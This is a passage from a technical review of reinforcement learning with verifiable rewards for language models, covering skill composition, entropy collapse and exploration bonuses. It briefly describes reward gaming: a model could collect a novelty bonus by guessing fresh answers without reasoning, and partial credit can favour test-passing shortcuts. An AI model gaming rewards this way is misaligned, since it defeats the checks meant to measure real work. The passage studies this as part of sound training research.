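Partial credit is less useful as a general replacement for pass/fail rewards. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared the two across several pretrained models and two algorithms, and found that partial credit did not consistently improve final performance. One small error can make a nearly correct program fail many tests, and partial credit then scores it below a program that passes most tests with a shortcut that will never pass the rest. In the DELTA experiment, partial credit helped the model reach its first full passes but could not by itself make them common.

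### Combining skills

In the two-step example, a model with both skills was assumed to always combine them correctly. In practice, it may rarely try the right combination, and it must then learn to combine the skills too. If it tries the right combination in one response out of 100, the practice described above raises the success probability only to 0.25%, and about 4% of groups of 16 contain a success. If it does so once in a million responses, the problem remains out of reach, even though each step now works half the time.

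Yuan and colleagues studied this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), using simple functions that transform strings of letters. A function might reverse a string or repeat its last letter. A composed problem applies one function to the result of another. There were 24 basic functions, according to *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reused the tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that models trained by reinforcement learning could handle new combinations of functions that the base model couldn't. Because the functions are artificial, the researchers could know which individual skills the model had before this training.

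*Select and Improve* (2026) reported a less favourable result for arithmetic in finite fields, which are number systems with a limited set of values. The model had to solve several subproblems in a row, carrying the intermediate results forward. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five subproblems substantially improved the model's performance on those chains if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. It brought no improvement if the fine-tuning had included only single subproblems, even though the model could already solve each one.

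The paper describes this result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. Both results could be right if the two models differed in how often they tried to combine skills before reinforcement learning. One model might have combined them correctly just often enough for correct combinations to appear in the samples, while the other almost never did. Sampling each model's answers to composed problems before training would reveal this difference, which can't be inferred from the number of skills or the model's accuracy on each one.

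Training on composed problems often helps a model solve longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. It compared training on these two-part problems with ordinary training, and tested both on three-part problems. Average accuracy was 69% with two-part training, compared with 40% with ordinary training, for a model with 4 billion parameters, and 78% compared with 58% for one with 30 billion. Because the models could solve many of the three-part problems even after ordinary training, the experiment shows transfer to longer chains, but not that a model learned to solve a problem it previously couldn't.

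The structure of a combination matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The trained models could handle expressions with new structures and with more numbers than they had seen in training. They learned balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (9 − 7) before deeply nested ones, and still had trouble with expressions whose complicated part is on the right, such as 9 − (7 − (5 − 3)), possibly because a model writing from left to right must commit to the 9 before it has worked out the rest.

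Training on separate skills is often not enough for a model to learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills and then tested them on problems that needed both. The models often solved more than 69% of single-skill problems, but in almost all cases failed to integrate the two skills. Transfer succeeded only when the skills were closely related and the model had practised both enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on composed tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills was not reliably enough for composed tasks. Sun and colleagues had better results with simulations of bouncing balls. A model trained separately on rotating containers and rotating objects could make solid gains on problems with both, though performance fell as the problems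 became more complex.

Training fails most clearly on problems that require a new strategy. In *OMEGA*, accuracy on these problems stayed near zero in most settings after training. Sun and colleagues also found persistent weaknesses on such problems, for example when special starting conditions make a ball repeat the same path forever. The expected answer then depends on noticing the repetition, and practice at calculating collisions does not necessarily make a model more likely to notice it.

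In every successful case, training rewarded something that the model could already do at least occasionally and that helped with the harder task. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment this was a slightly shorter problem, in DELTA a factory that passed some of the tests, and in *Select and Improve* a chain that fine-tuning had already made possible. Graded difficulty, partial credit and existing component skills increase the number of successes early in training, but none of them guarantees that these successes will lead to the full solution.

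### Evidence from mathematics problems

Ordinary mathematics problems don't divide into known steps, so researchers usually look for problems that a model failed before training and solved afterwards. Some of these changes are due to chance, especially when the model had few attempts at each problem before training.

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked 3,795 problems that a model failed to solve in its first eight samples. During training, "cumulative" pass@8 on these problems rose to about 65%, and "cumulative" average accuracy rose to about 49%. Eight failures are weak evidence that a problem is unsolvable for the model, because they show only, with 95% confidence, that its success probability is below 31%. Ye and colleagues don't define "cumulative", and if it means solved at least once so far, repeated sampling alone could produce much of the rise. Their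 standard runs make six passes through the training problems and sample each problem eight times per pass. Over those 48 attempts, a model that never improved would have a 62% chance of solving a problem at least once if its success probability were 2%. The average accuracy of 49% suggests real learning if it measures how often the model succeeds at that point in training.

Their training was also label-free, meaning it never used the correct answers. The algorithm rewarded each response according to how many others in its group gave the same answer, and it excluded the answer itself from the update so that the model could not just learn to repeat a popular answer. When every answer in a group is wrong, this method still produces a training signal, but the signal favours the reasoning behind the most common wrong answer. Any real progress on these problems therefore probably came from training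 on other problems. The experiment supports transfer between problems but provides little evidence of how standard RLVR with correct labels would perform.

In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how many problems can switch between solved and unsolved within a few steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a fixed set of 1,024 problems, then continued training twice from the same point, changing only the random sampling. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts succeeded.

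| Continuation | Newly solved | No longer solved | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 116 | +4 |
| Second | 118 | 103 | +15 |

The numbers are averages over three runs, rounded to whole problems. Zhu and colleagues call the first continuation the good one because it had more newly solved problems and slightly earlier first successes. But its net gain was smaller, so a count of newly solved problems means little without a count of newly failed ones. Gains and losses nearly balanced, which suggests that most of the changes came from sampling luck on problems with success probabilities around 1 in 64.

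Judged this way, the results of Cai and colleagues are much stronger. For each of five models, they sorted the training problems by how many attempts the model needed to solve them, up to 256. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a few solutions from a teacher model, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty and sorted the problems again. If most problems were still unsolved, they included easier ones so that the training groups still contained some successes. As the model improved, they could move towards harder problems.

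Curriculum training raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 (a set of 500 competition problems) by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The five base models failed to solve a test problem in 538 cases, and the curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these. The total number of unsolved cases fell to 350, so about 38 previously solved cases must have become unsolved. Newly solved cases outnumbered newly unsolved ones by about 6 to 1, which chance can't explain.

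The exact counts are uncertain. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Cai and colleagues list 86 unsolved problems before training, but the model's reported benchmark scores imply only 53. Excluding this model leaves 173 gains and 33 losses, which is still a large improvement. Some base scores also seem too low to reflect reasoning ability alone. A model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning solved only 15% of MATH500 on the first attempt, compared with 50% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If a length limit or the answer format lowered its score, part of its improvement may come from learning to finish its answers properly.

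The average for ordinary RLVR also combines very different results. Across the three benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 14 points for Qwen3-8B and fell by 15 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ordinary RLVR can therefore raise pass@256 without a curriculum or a teacher, though Qwen3-8B started from unexpectedly low scores.

The curriculum's advantage over ordinary RLVR may come partly from the teacher's solutions. Each round used only 20 to 43 of them, but at least half were for problems the model had not solved within 256 attempts. A few worked solutions can teach a model a new approach or a better way of organising its answers. Cai and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning on these solutions alone, or the curriculum without it, so their results support the combination but don't show how much the order of the problems contributes.

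### Solutions to open problems

Some AI systems have contributed solutions to some of the previously unsolved Erdős problems, a large collection of questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed.

If a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, it can't have memorised the solution, so the result is good evidence that the whole system can do more than repeat its training data. It doesn't show what RLVR contributed, because the system also depends on pretraining and fine-tuning, and possibly on software tools and a search over many attempts. To isolate the effect of RLVR, researchers would have to give the same problem to the model from before RLVR training, with the same tools, checks and number of attempts.

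A few hundred failures by the earlier model wouldn't show that it was unable to find a proof. A model that finds a proof once in 100,000 attempts will almost certainly fail 300 times in a row. Researchers would have to run the earlier model far more often to tell whether training had made a rare success common or made success possible for the first time.

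## Why do a model's outputs narrow, and does higher entropy help?

Practice on easier problems helps with a hard one only if the model still tries the approach that solves it, and RLVR tends to reduce the number of approaches a model tries. In many runs, the entropy of the next token drops sharply early in training, which researchers call entropy collapse. The responses in a group then resemble one another, so taking more samples adds little. Many training methods are designed to keep entropy high, with mixed results.

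### How successes crowd one another out

Suppose a model uses strategy A in 50% of its responses to a problem and strategy B in 10%. Both always work, and the other 40% of responses fail. Give each strategy its own score in a softmax. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, derive how fast the policy gradient changes the score $u_b$ of a strategy $b$ in such a model:

$$\frac{du_b}{dt} = q_b\,(\mu_b - \bar\mu)$$

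Here $q_b$ is the probability that the model uses the strategy, $\mu_b$ is the strategy's success rate, and $\bar\mu$ is the average success rate over all responses, 0.6 in this example. A's score rises at a speed of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and B's at 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. A's score rises five times as fast only because the model samples A five times as often.

If training follows this formula until the model succeeds on 90% of attempts, A ends up with 82% of the responses and B with 8%. B becomes rarer even though every response that used it earned the full reward. The ideal solution under a KL penalty would multiply both probabilities by 1.5, to 75% and 15%. In the gradient model, A's lead keeps growing as long as some responses fail. Even an exact tie between two strategies is unstable, because a small lead from lucky sampling grows the same way.

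A strategy with a below-average success rate becomes less likely from the start. If B worked only half the time, the average success rate would be 55% and B's score would fall immediately, even if B were the only strategy that solved some other problem. Once B is rare, few groups contain it, so training has little chance to reinforce it again.

### What moves entropy up or down

Reinforcement doesn't always lower entropy. In Wu and colleagues' counterexample with one right and one wrong response, entropy rises as the probability of the right one goes from 10% to 50%. Applying the same update again raises that probability to 90%, and entropy falls back to its starting value. Rewarding a rare success therefore spreads the distribution out at first and narrows it once the success has become common.

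A general rule covers both cases. If training changes the score of each token $v$ by a small amount $\Delta z_v$, the softmax changes its probability by $p(v)(\Delta z_v - \overline{\Delta z})$, where the bar denotes the average under $p$. Substituting this into the entropy formula gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_p\big(\ln p(v),\ \Delta z_v\big)$$

Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, meaning that the tokens that gain most were already probable. It rises when improbable tokens gain most, which makes the covariance negative.

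Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this relation to explain entropy collapse in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. A token's score rises with its advantage, and successful responses consist mostly of tokens that the model already considered likely, so the covariance is usually positive. They also fitted a curve to the relation between a model's entropy $H$ and its test performance $R$ during training:

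$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training setup. Performance rises as entropy falls, reaching a ceiling of $b - a$ at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues interpret this as the model trading entropy for performance and no longer improving once it has no entropy left.

The fit describes runs in which entropy and performance change together, so it doesn't show that adding entropy would improve a model. Along the curve, higher entropy corresponds to lower performance. An intervention could help only by moving the run to a different curve with a higher ceiling.

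Their two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, target the tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a small subset of these tokens, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them instead. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) used KL-Cov as a comparison method and penalised only 0.02% of tokens.

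*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared these and other methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the order by accuracy didn't match the order by entropy. Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy over five benchmarks at the smaller size, and KL-Cov at the larger. A method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its models still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of MATH500 when they always chose the most probable token. *DAPO* scored highest of the 7-billion-parameter models in the same test, at 77.2%, but with 64 attempts per problem KL-Cov solved 94.0% and *DAPO* 92.6%.

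The 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run also failed late in training. Its MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, while responses grew to the length limit and the share containing a boxed answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly all attempts were failing, so in most updates the model had no difference in rewards to learn from. Clip-Cov, which acts on very few tokens, did little to help the model recover.

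### The tokens where responses divide

Average entropy is a crude measure because the preceding text nearly determines most tokens in a response. After "the sum of the first 20 odd", the next word is almost certainly "numbers", whereas the first words of a solution can determine which method the model uses. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) restrict training updates to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, and attribute a substantial part of RLVR's gains to these tokens.

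Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, measured which predictions RLVR changes. They took responses from two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and compared each trained model's next-token distribution with the base model's at every position. The distributions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for DAPO-32B and more than 98% for the SimpleRL-Zoo model. The differences were largest near the beginning of the response, where a model chooses its approach.

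These few positions account for most of the improvement. Meng and colleagues let the base model write each response, but took the next token from the trained model, SimpleRL-Zoo, wherever the two models' predictions differed substantially. Changing about 38 tokens per response, or 4%, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. In the reverse experiment, putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's responses lowered its accuracy to the base model's level. Reproducing DAPO-32B's much larger improvement took about 280 substitutions per response.

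Not all of these positions have high entropy. The SimpleRL-Zoo model's predictions changed mainly where the base model had been uncertain, but DAPO-32B also changed many predictions that the base model had been confident about. Training only on high-entropy tokens would leave those predictions out.

At the positions that changed, DAPO-32B's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time, and the SimpleRL-Zoo model's was more than 90% of the time. These tokens had a probability below 0.01 in the base model in only about 5% of cases for DAPO-32B and almost none for the SimpleRL-Zoo model. RLVR thus mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible under the base model. Meng and colleagues point out that the few unlikely tokens it promotes may still matter.

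### Methods for keeping entropy up

The simplest way to raise entropy is to add the entropy of the next token, multiplied by a coefficient, to the training objective. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that plain GRPO reached a plateau and then collapsed, and that adding the entropy term made it collapse sooner. The term made out-of-place words such as "cost" more common in mathematical reasoning, but did not bring back useful rare words such as "wait" and "however". A refinement adjusts the coefficient during training to keep entropy above a chosen minimum, but the term still rewards any variety, useful or not.

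A higher temperature, which changes only the sampling, not the weights, has the same weakness. If an unusual opening has a probability of 0.001 and the only alternative has 0.999, a temperature of 1.5 raises the unusual opening's probability to about 0.01. But the higher temperature also applies to every digit and sign in the calculation that follows. If each of 100 routine tokens is right with a probability of 0.999, the model gets all of them right 90% of the time at temperature 1 and only 37% of the time at 1.5.

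Yue and colleagues tested whether lower entropy explains the base model's lead in pass@k at large k. They raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's at temperature 0.6. This improved its pass@k slightly, but the base model was still ahead. They conclude that reduced entropy contributes to the narrowing but can't fully explain it. Matching average entropy doesn't necessarily bring back lost methods, because the added variety may be only in the wording.

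Asymmetric clipping changes the training updates instead. With the usual limit of 20% on each increase in a token's probability, a token at 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 never reaches it, because a probability can't exceed 1. The limit therefore mainly restricts rare tokens. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. If a token started at 0.001 and rose by the maximum in every round of sampling, it would reach 0.5 in about 26 rounds instead of 35.

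*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the clipping rule contributes to entropy collapse. Entropy falls when clipping limits increases in the probability of tokens with a positive advantage, and rises when it limits decreases for tokens with a negative advantage. Loosening the limit on increases, as *DAPO* does, or tightening the limit on decreases should therefore keep entropy higher.

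Meng and colleagues compared upper clipping limits of 20% and 28% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same training data. With the higher limit, the trained model had higher entropy where its predictions had changed, and a much larger share of its newly preferred tokens had been very improbable in the base model. Asymmetric clipping therefore helps some rare tokens become common, provided they appear in a rewarded response, though this still happened infrequently overall.

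A KL penalty offers rare strategies little protection, even though its ideal solution keeps correct strategies in their original proportions. The penalty averages over responses from the current policy, so a strategy that the policy no longer uses hardly affects it. If the policy drops a strategy that the reference model uses 1% of the time and keeps the others in proportion, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01. At a coefficient of 0.001, this lowers the objective by only 0.00001. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, adding a penalty with that coefficient left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, for reasons that remain unclear.

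Huang and colleagues use a KL divergence in the opposite direction, which grows without limit as the probability of a protected token approaches zero. Their method, low-probability regularization (Lp-Reg), first removes tokens that are probably noise by discarding every token with less than 2% of the most likely token's probability. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the next token is "so" with probability 0.70, "then" with 0.25, "wait" with 0.04 and "cost" with 0.01. The threshold is 0.014, so Lp-Reg discards "cost" and keeps "wait".

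The penalty then discourages the policy from moving away from this filtered distribution. It applies only when a sampled token has passed the filter, is among the least probable 1% or so in the batch, and has a negative advantage. These rare tokens therefore lose less probability when a response is unsuccessful, and updates from successful responses don't change.

With Lp-Reg, Qwen3-14B-Base reached an average accuracy of 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points higher than with earlier methods. Huang and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model for about 3,000 steps (81,204 GPU hours) without a collapse. These results show more stable training and higher accuracy, but average accuracy doesn't measure whether the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

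The filter also limits what Lp-Reg can preserve. When the most likely token has a probability of 0.9, the method treats any token below 0.018 as noise. It can keep a plausible alternative from disappearing, but it doesn't protect a decisive step that the model takes once in a thousand attempts.

### Token entropy and answer entropy

Wu and colleagues compared the entropy of the next token with the entropy of the final answer. They drew 32 responses per question on five mathematics benchmarks, before and after RLVR.

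| Trained model | Token entropy | Answer entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |
| AceReason-7B | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 69.2% → 75.2% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 69.2% → 74.7% |
| AceReason-14B | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 75.4% → 79.6% |

Answer entropy fell for every model, but token entropy rose for ProRL and DAPO-32B, so the answers from these two models became more predictable even though their wording became less so. After training, Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy than AceReason-7B but slightly higher answer entropy, although both started from the same model. Someone who monitors only token entropy during training could therefore misjudge how varied the answers are.

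Token entropy also doesn't account for response length. The entropy of a whole response is roughly the average entropy per token multiplied by the number of tokens. ProRL's responses shortened from 10,422 to 6,479 tokens on average, so the estimated total fell by about a quarter even though the average per token rose. DAPO-32B's responses grew from 1,426 to 4,989 tokens, and the estimated total rose more than fivefold. Yet answers became more concentrated in both cases.

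A fall in answer entropy isn't necessarily harmful, because the measure also counts wrong and missing answers. If a model is right half the time and spreads its other responses evenly over ten wrong answers, its answer entropy is 1.84. If training raises its accuracy to 90%, as it should, the entropy falls to 0.56. Neither measure counts the different correct methods that a model uses.

### Solutions that the model no longer starts

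In Countdown, the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so researchers can count the correct methods directly. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, for example, 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 both work. Zhou and Li group solutions by their first number and operator, which they call the entrance, so these two share the entrance "4 ×". The probability of solving a problem through a given entrance is the probability of starting with it multiplied by the probability of then finishing correctly.

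Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a pretrained model, with PPO and no KL penalty. At several points during training, they drew 320 samples for each of 150 new problems and counted how many of the valid solutions appeared.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
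| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose more than fivefold, while the share of valid solutions fell by two thirds. The share also fell, from 56.4% to 28.6%, on the 58 problems that the model solved at both steps, so the decline wasn't only because the model stopped solving some problems. A public GRPO run that started from the instruction-tuned version of the same model had a similar decline, from 46.7% to 26.8%.

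Zhou and Li measure the decline from step 50 because the pretrained model rarely wrote its answer in a valid format. At step 275, the model still found slightly more solutions than before training and had a higher pass@256. Early training made many solutions practical to find, probably in part by teaching the format, but the model later stopped finding most of them.

To locate the loss, they measured the probability of each token in 1,530 valid, program-written solutions at steps 25 and 275. Between those steps, log-probability per token fell on average by 4.50 up to the first operator, a drop in probability by a factor of about 90, but by only 0.28 after it, a factor of 1.3. In the GRPO run, the falls were 8.08 and 0.71, or factors of about 3,200 and 2.

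The model could still complete solutions that it rarely started on its own. Zhou and Li supplied a valid entrance as a short opening, such as "Let me try: 4 \*". At step 275, the model finished a valid solution through that entrance in 21.2% of attempts, compared with 1.8% without the opening. At step 50, the rate with the opening was only 11.3%, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions while starting them less often.

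Zhou and Li also found 28 entrances that had led to solutions at step 50 but to none in 320 samples at step 275. When they gave the later model these entrances, it completed a solution in 52.9% of attempts, about as often as the earlier model (47.5%). A method can therefore disappear from the samples even though the model would succeed with it about half the time.

Zhou and Li compared several ways of changing the step-275 model on 100 of the problems, with 64 samples per problem. General randomness restored little of the lost variety.

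| Change | pass@1 | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Ask for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Blend layers 20–28 with their weights from step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Take half the samples from the step-50 model | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Blending the weights increased variety by more than a third without a measurable loss of accuracy. Using the earlier model for half the samples recovered more solutions but reduced pass@1 sharply. Both methods need a saved copy of the model from before its outputs narrowed.

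Countdown problems are unusually easy to finish once the opening is in place, because only 6 to 10 tokens remain. The trained model also did well on ordinary mathematics problems when Zhou and Li supplied a first calculation that only the base model had used, reaching the right answer in 85.0% of attempts on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500. But both collections are relatively easy. In Yang's tests on harder problems, models seldom solved the ones they had lost during training, even when given a long correct beginning, so a missing opening can't explain all losses.

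Narrower openings don't always reduce the number of problems a model solves, either, because a model that loses one method may still have another that works. Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation on six mathematics benchmarks. It fell by 30% in the 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo model, while pass@64 hardly changed, from 75.4% to 76.0%. On one GSM8K problem about baking cookies, the base model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct responses. The trained model never did so in 64 attempts and usually set up an equation instead, but it still solved the problem.

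RLVR can also raise accuracy without much narrowing. OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, was trained first on worked examples, then on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and finally with RLVR. From the first stage to the last, pass@1 rose from 44.7% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.1% to 82.8%, while the entropy of the first calculation fell only from 1.19 to 1.14. OLMo-3 and the Qwen models differ in pretraining as well as in these stages, so we can't tell from this comparison what preserved the variety.

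## What do exploration bonuses add?

Raising entropy makes a model's responses more varied, but it doesn't account for what the model has already tried. If a model has given the same wrong answer 900 times, a higher temperature makes other answers somewhat more likely, including ones that have failed just as often. Directed exploration records past attempts and adds extra reward, called an exploration bonus, when the model tries something new.

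The simplest kind is a count-based bonus. If the model has tried an option $n$ times, the bonus for trying it is

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $c$ sets its size. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and $c$ is 0.1. A final answer seen 900 times then earns a bonus of 0.1/30, or 0.0033, and an answer seen once earns 0.1. A correct answer is still worth far more than either, but the newer of two wrong answers now scores 30 times as much as the older one. A group that contains only failures can therefore produce a training signal, which it never does in plain GRPO.

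Such bonuses became well known through video games. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key before scoring any points, so random moves almost never earn a reward. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare et al., 2016) estimated how often a program had seen similar screens and rewarded it for reaching rare ones. In 2018, Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced random network distillation, which trains one network to predict the output of another with fixed random weights. The predictions are poor on unfamiliar screens, so the prediction error can serve as the bonus. A program using this method beat the average human score in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

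### Counting final answers

A game shows the same screen many times, but a language model almost never writes the same long response twice. If an algorithm counted whole responses, nearly every count would be 1 and every response in a group would earn the same bonus. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which would cancel the bonus.

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) count final answers instead. Their base models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per training question on average, even with many samples, so the counts are informative. The bonus is $c \cdot \min(1, 1/\sqrt{N})$, where $N$ is the number of times the answer has appeared for that question so far in training.

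They also found a reason to want such a bonus when they compared a GRPO run with plain sampling from the base model, giving both the same number of attempts at the same training questions. GRPO solved questions faster at first, but the base model eventually solved more. GRPO also produced fewer distinct answers to the questions it had not yet solved. Those questions give no reward signal, so this loss of diversity must have spread from the questions the model had already learned to solve.

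With the count bonus, the model solved more training questions, but its test scores didn't improve consistently. Song and colleagues suspect that repeated visits to wrong answers do harm. In older uses of count bonuses, rewards are noisy, so it takes several trials to estimate how good an option is. A verifier always scores a given answer the same way, so one trial is enough to show that the answer is wrong, but the bonus still rewards further visits to it.

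They tried two main corrections. One subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive signal the first three times it appears and a negative one from the fifth time on. The other ignores history and penalises each response by the fraction of its group made up of other responses with the same answer. If six of eight responses give 210 and two give 380, the penalties are 5/8 for each 210 and 1/8 for each 380. The results below were measured at the end of training and averaged over four sets of competition problems and three runs. The instruction-tuned Llama model trained on an easier set of problems than the Qwen model, which was only pretrained.

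| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B pass@1 | Llama-3.1-8B pass@32 | Qwen2.5-7B pass@1 | Qwen2.5-7B pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5% | 39.5% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| Count bonus | 23.3% | 42.5% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| Count bonus minus a constant | 22.8% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Penalty for repeats | 23.8% | 42.6% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

The corrected bonuses add between 1 and 3 points, and the standard deviation between runs is as high as 1.8 points. For Llama, much of the gain comes from a smaller decline late in training. GRPO's pass@32 peaked at 46.5% during training, almost the same as the 46.7% with the penalty for repeats.

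A model can also earn a count bonus without changing its reasoning, by writing down an answer it has never given. On an AIME problem, where answers run from 0 to 999, a model that gave a new number each time would reach the right one after about 500 attempts on average, and the verifier would reward it even though it had done no mathematics. To prevent this, Song and colleagues leave the answer's tokens out of the update, so training changes only the reasoning before it.

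Counting answers has limits too, because it treats two quite different methods as one option if they lead to the same wrong number. Counting is also as useless for programs or proofs as it is for whole responses, because nearly every one is new.

### Novelty in the network's representations

A bonus can instead measure how similar two responses are. For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, from which it predicts the next token. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, average these lists over a response and compress the result to 512 numbers, written as a vector $h$. The bonus for response $i$ in a group of $G$ is

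$$b_i = h_i^\top \Big(\kappa I + \sum_{j=1}^{G} h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h_i$$

The matrix in brackets records the directions in which the group's vectors point, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\kappa$ is a small constant that ensures the matrix can be inverted. Inverting it makes the bonus small in directions that many responses share. Suppose 15 of 16 responses have the same vector, the last has a vector perpendicular to it, both vectors have length 1, and $\kappa$ is 1. The 15 similar responses get a bonus of 1/16 each and the unusual one gets 1/2. Here the bonus is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of responses of that type, so it works like a count-based bonus. Real vectors overlap partly, so a response can be partly new.

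Tuyls and colleagues added this bonus to the reward while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. Plain GRPO, as usual, raised pass@k at small $k$ and lowered it at large $k$. With the bonus, the trained model matched or exceeded the base model at large $k$, with a limited loss at small $k$. On the 2024 AIME, it solved as many problems with 80 attempts as the plain GRPO model did with 256, though that test has only 30 problems.

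The base model also assigned the new model's responses a lower likelihood than its own, and GRPO's responses a higher one. Tuyls and colleagues take this as a sign of new behaviour. But the comparison includes both right and wrong responses, so it shows only that the model writes differently and can't establish that it reasons better.

To test the measure without any training, they drew thousands of responses to each problem from a fixed model and sent them to the verifier in order of novelty. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved the number of checks needed to find a correct response by more than 50% on four of five tasks, compared with a random order. Ordering by novelty doesn't reduce the number of responses the model has to generate. The gains were largest on hard questions and for strong models. The weakest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gained nothing or did worse, possibly because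 a weak model's hidden states don't separate new ideas from new phrasings.

The method also stopped helping when responses were sampled at a temperature of 1.5. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent text looks novel in the hidden states without being any more likely to contain an answer. Researchers who work on games call this the noisy-TV problem, in which a program rewarded for seeing unpredictable images stops in front of a screen of static.

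During training, the bonus compares a response only with others in the same batch, so a bad idea that appears once in every batch will look new each time, however often it has failed before.

The effect of a bonus also depends on whether the algorithm adds it before or after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the algorithm adds it before, the bonus's size cancels out in a group where every response fails. One unusual response alongside 15 identical ones then gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87, the same as a single correct answer among 16 would get. Song and colleagues add their bonus after the division, which keeps it small.

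### Reaching a solution that has not appeared

An algorithm can give a bonus only to responses the model has sampled, so it can make a solution that has never appeared more likely only indirectly. It can do this by lowering the probability of options the model has exhausted, or by reinforcing new responses that resemble the missing solution.

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.001 and a few wrong answers make up 90% of responses. If training eliminates those wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the other responses the same, the success probability rises to 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and the share of 16-response groups with at least one success rises from 1.6% to 15%. In general, removing a share $\rho$ of the probability multiplies the success probability $s$ by $1/(1-\rho)$. If $s$ starts at one in a million, removing 90% raises it only to one in 100,000, and reaching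 0.001 would require removing 99.9%.

Song and colleagues analyse this in a simplified setting with many reasoning paths and few answers. If avoiding one path teaches the algorithm nothing about others, counting answers doesn't help, and in the worst case the wait depends on how rare the successful paths are. The wait shortens if, after seeing a wrong answer, the algorithm can avoid a share of all the paths that lead to it. For a right answer reached by a share $p$ of the paths, their upper bound on the average wait is

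$$\frac{1-\bar\rho}{p}$$

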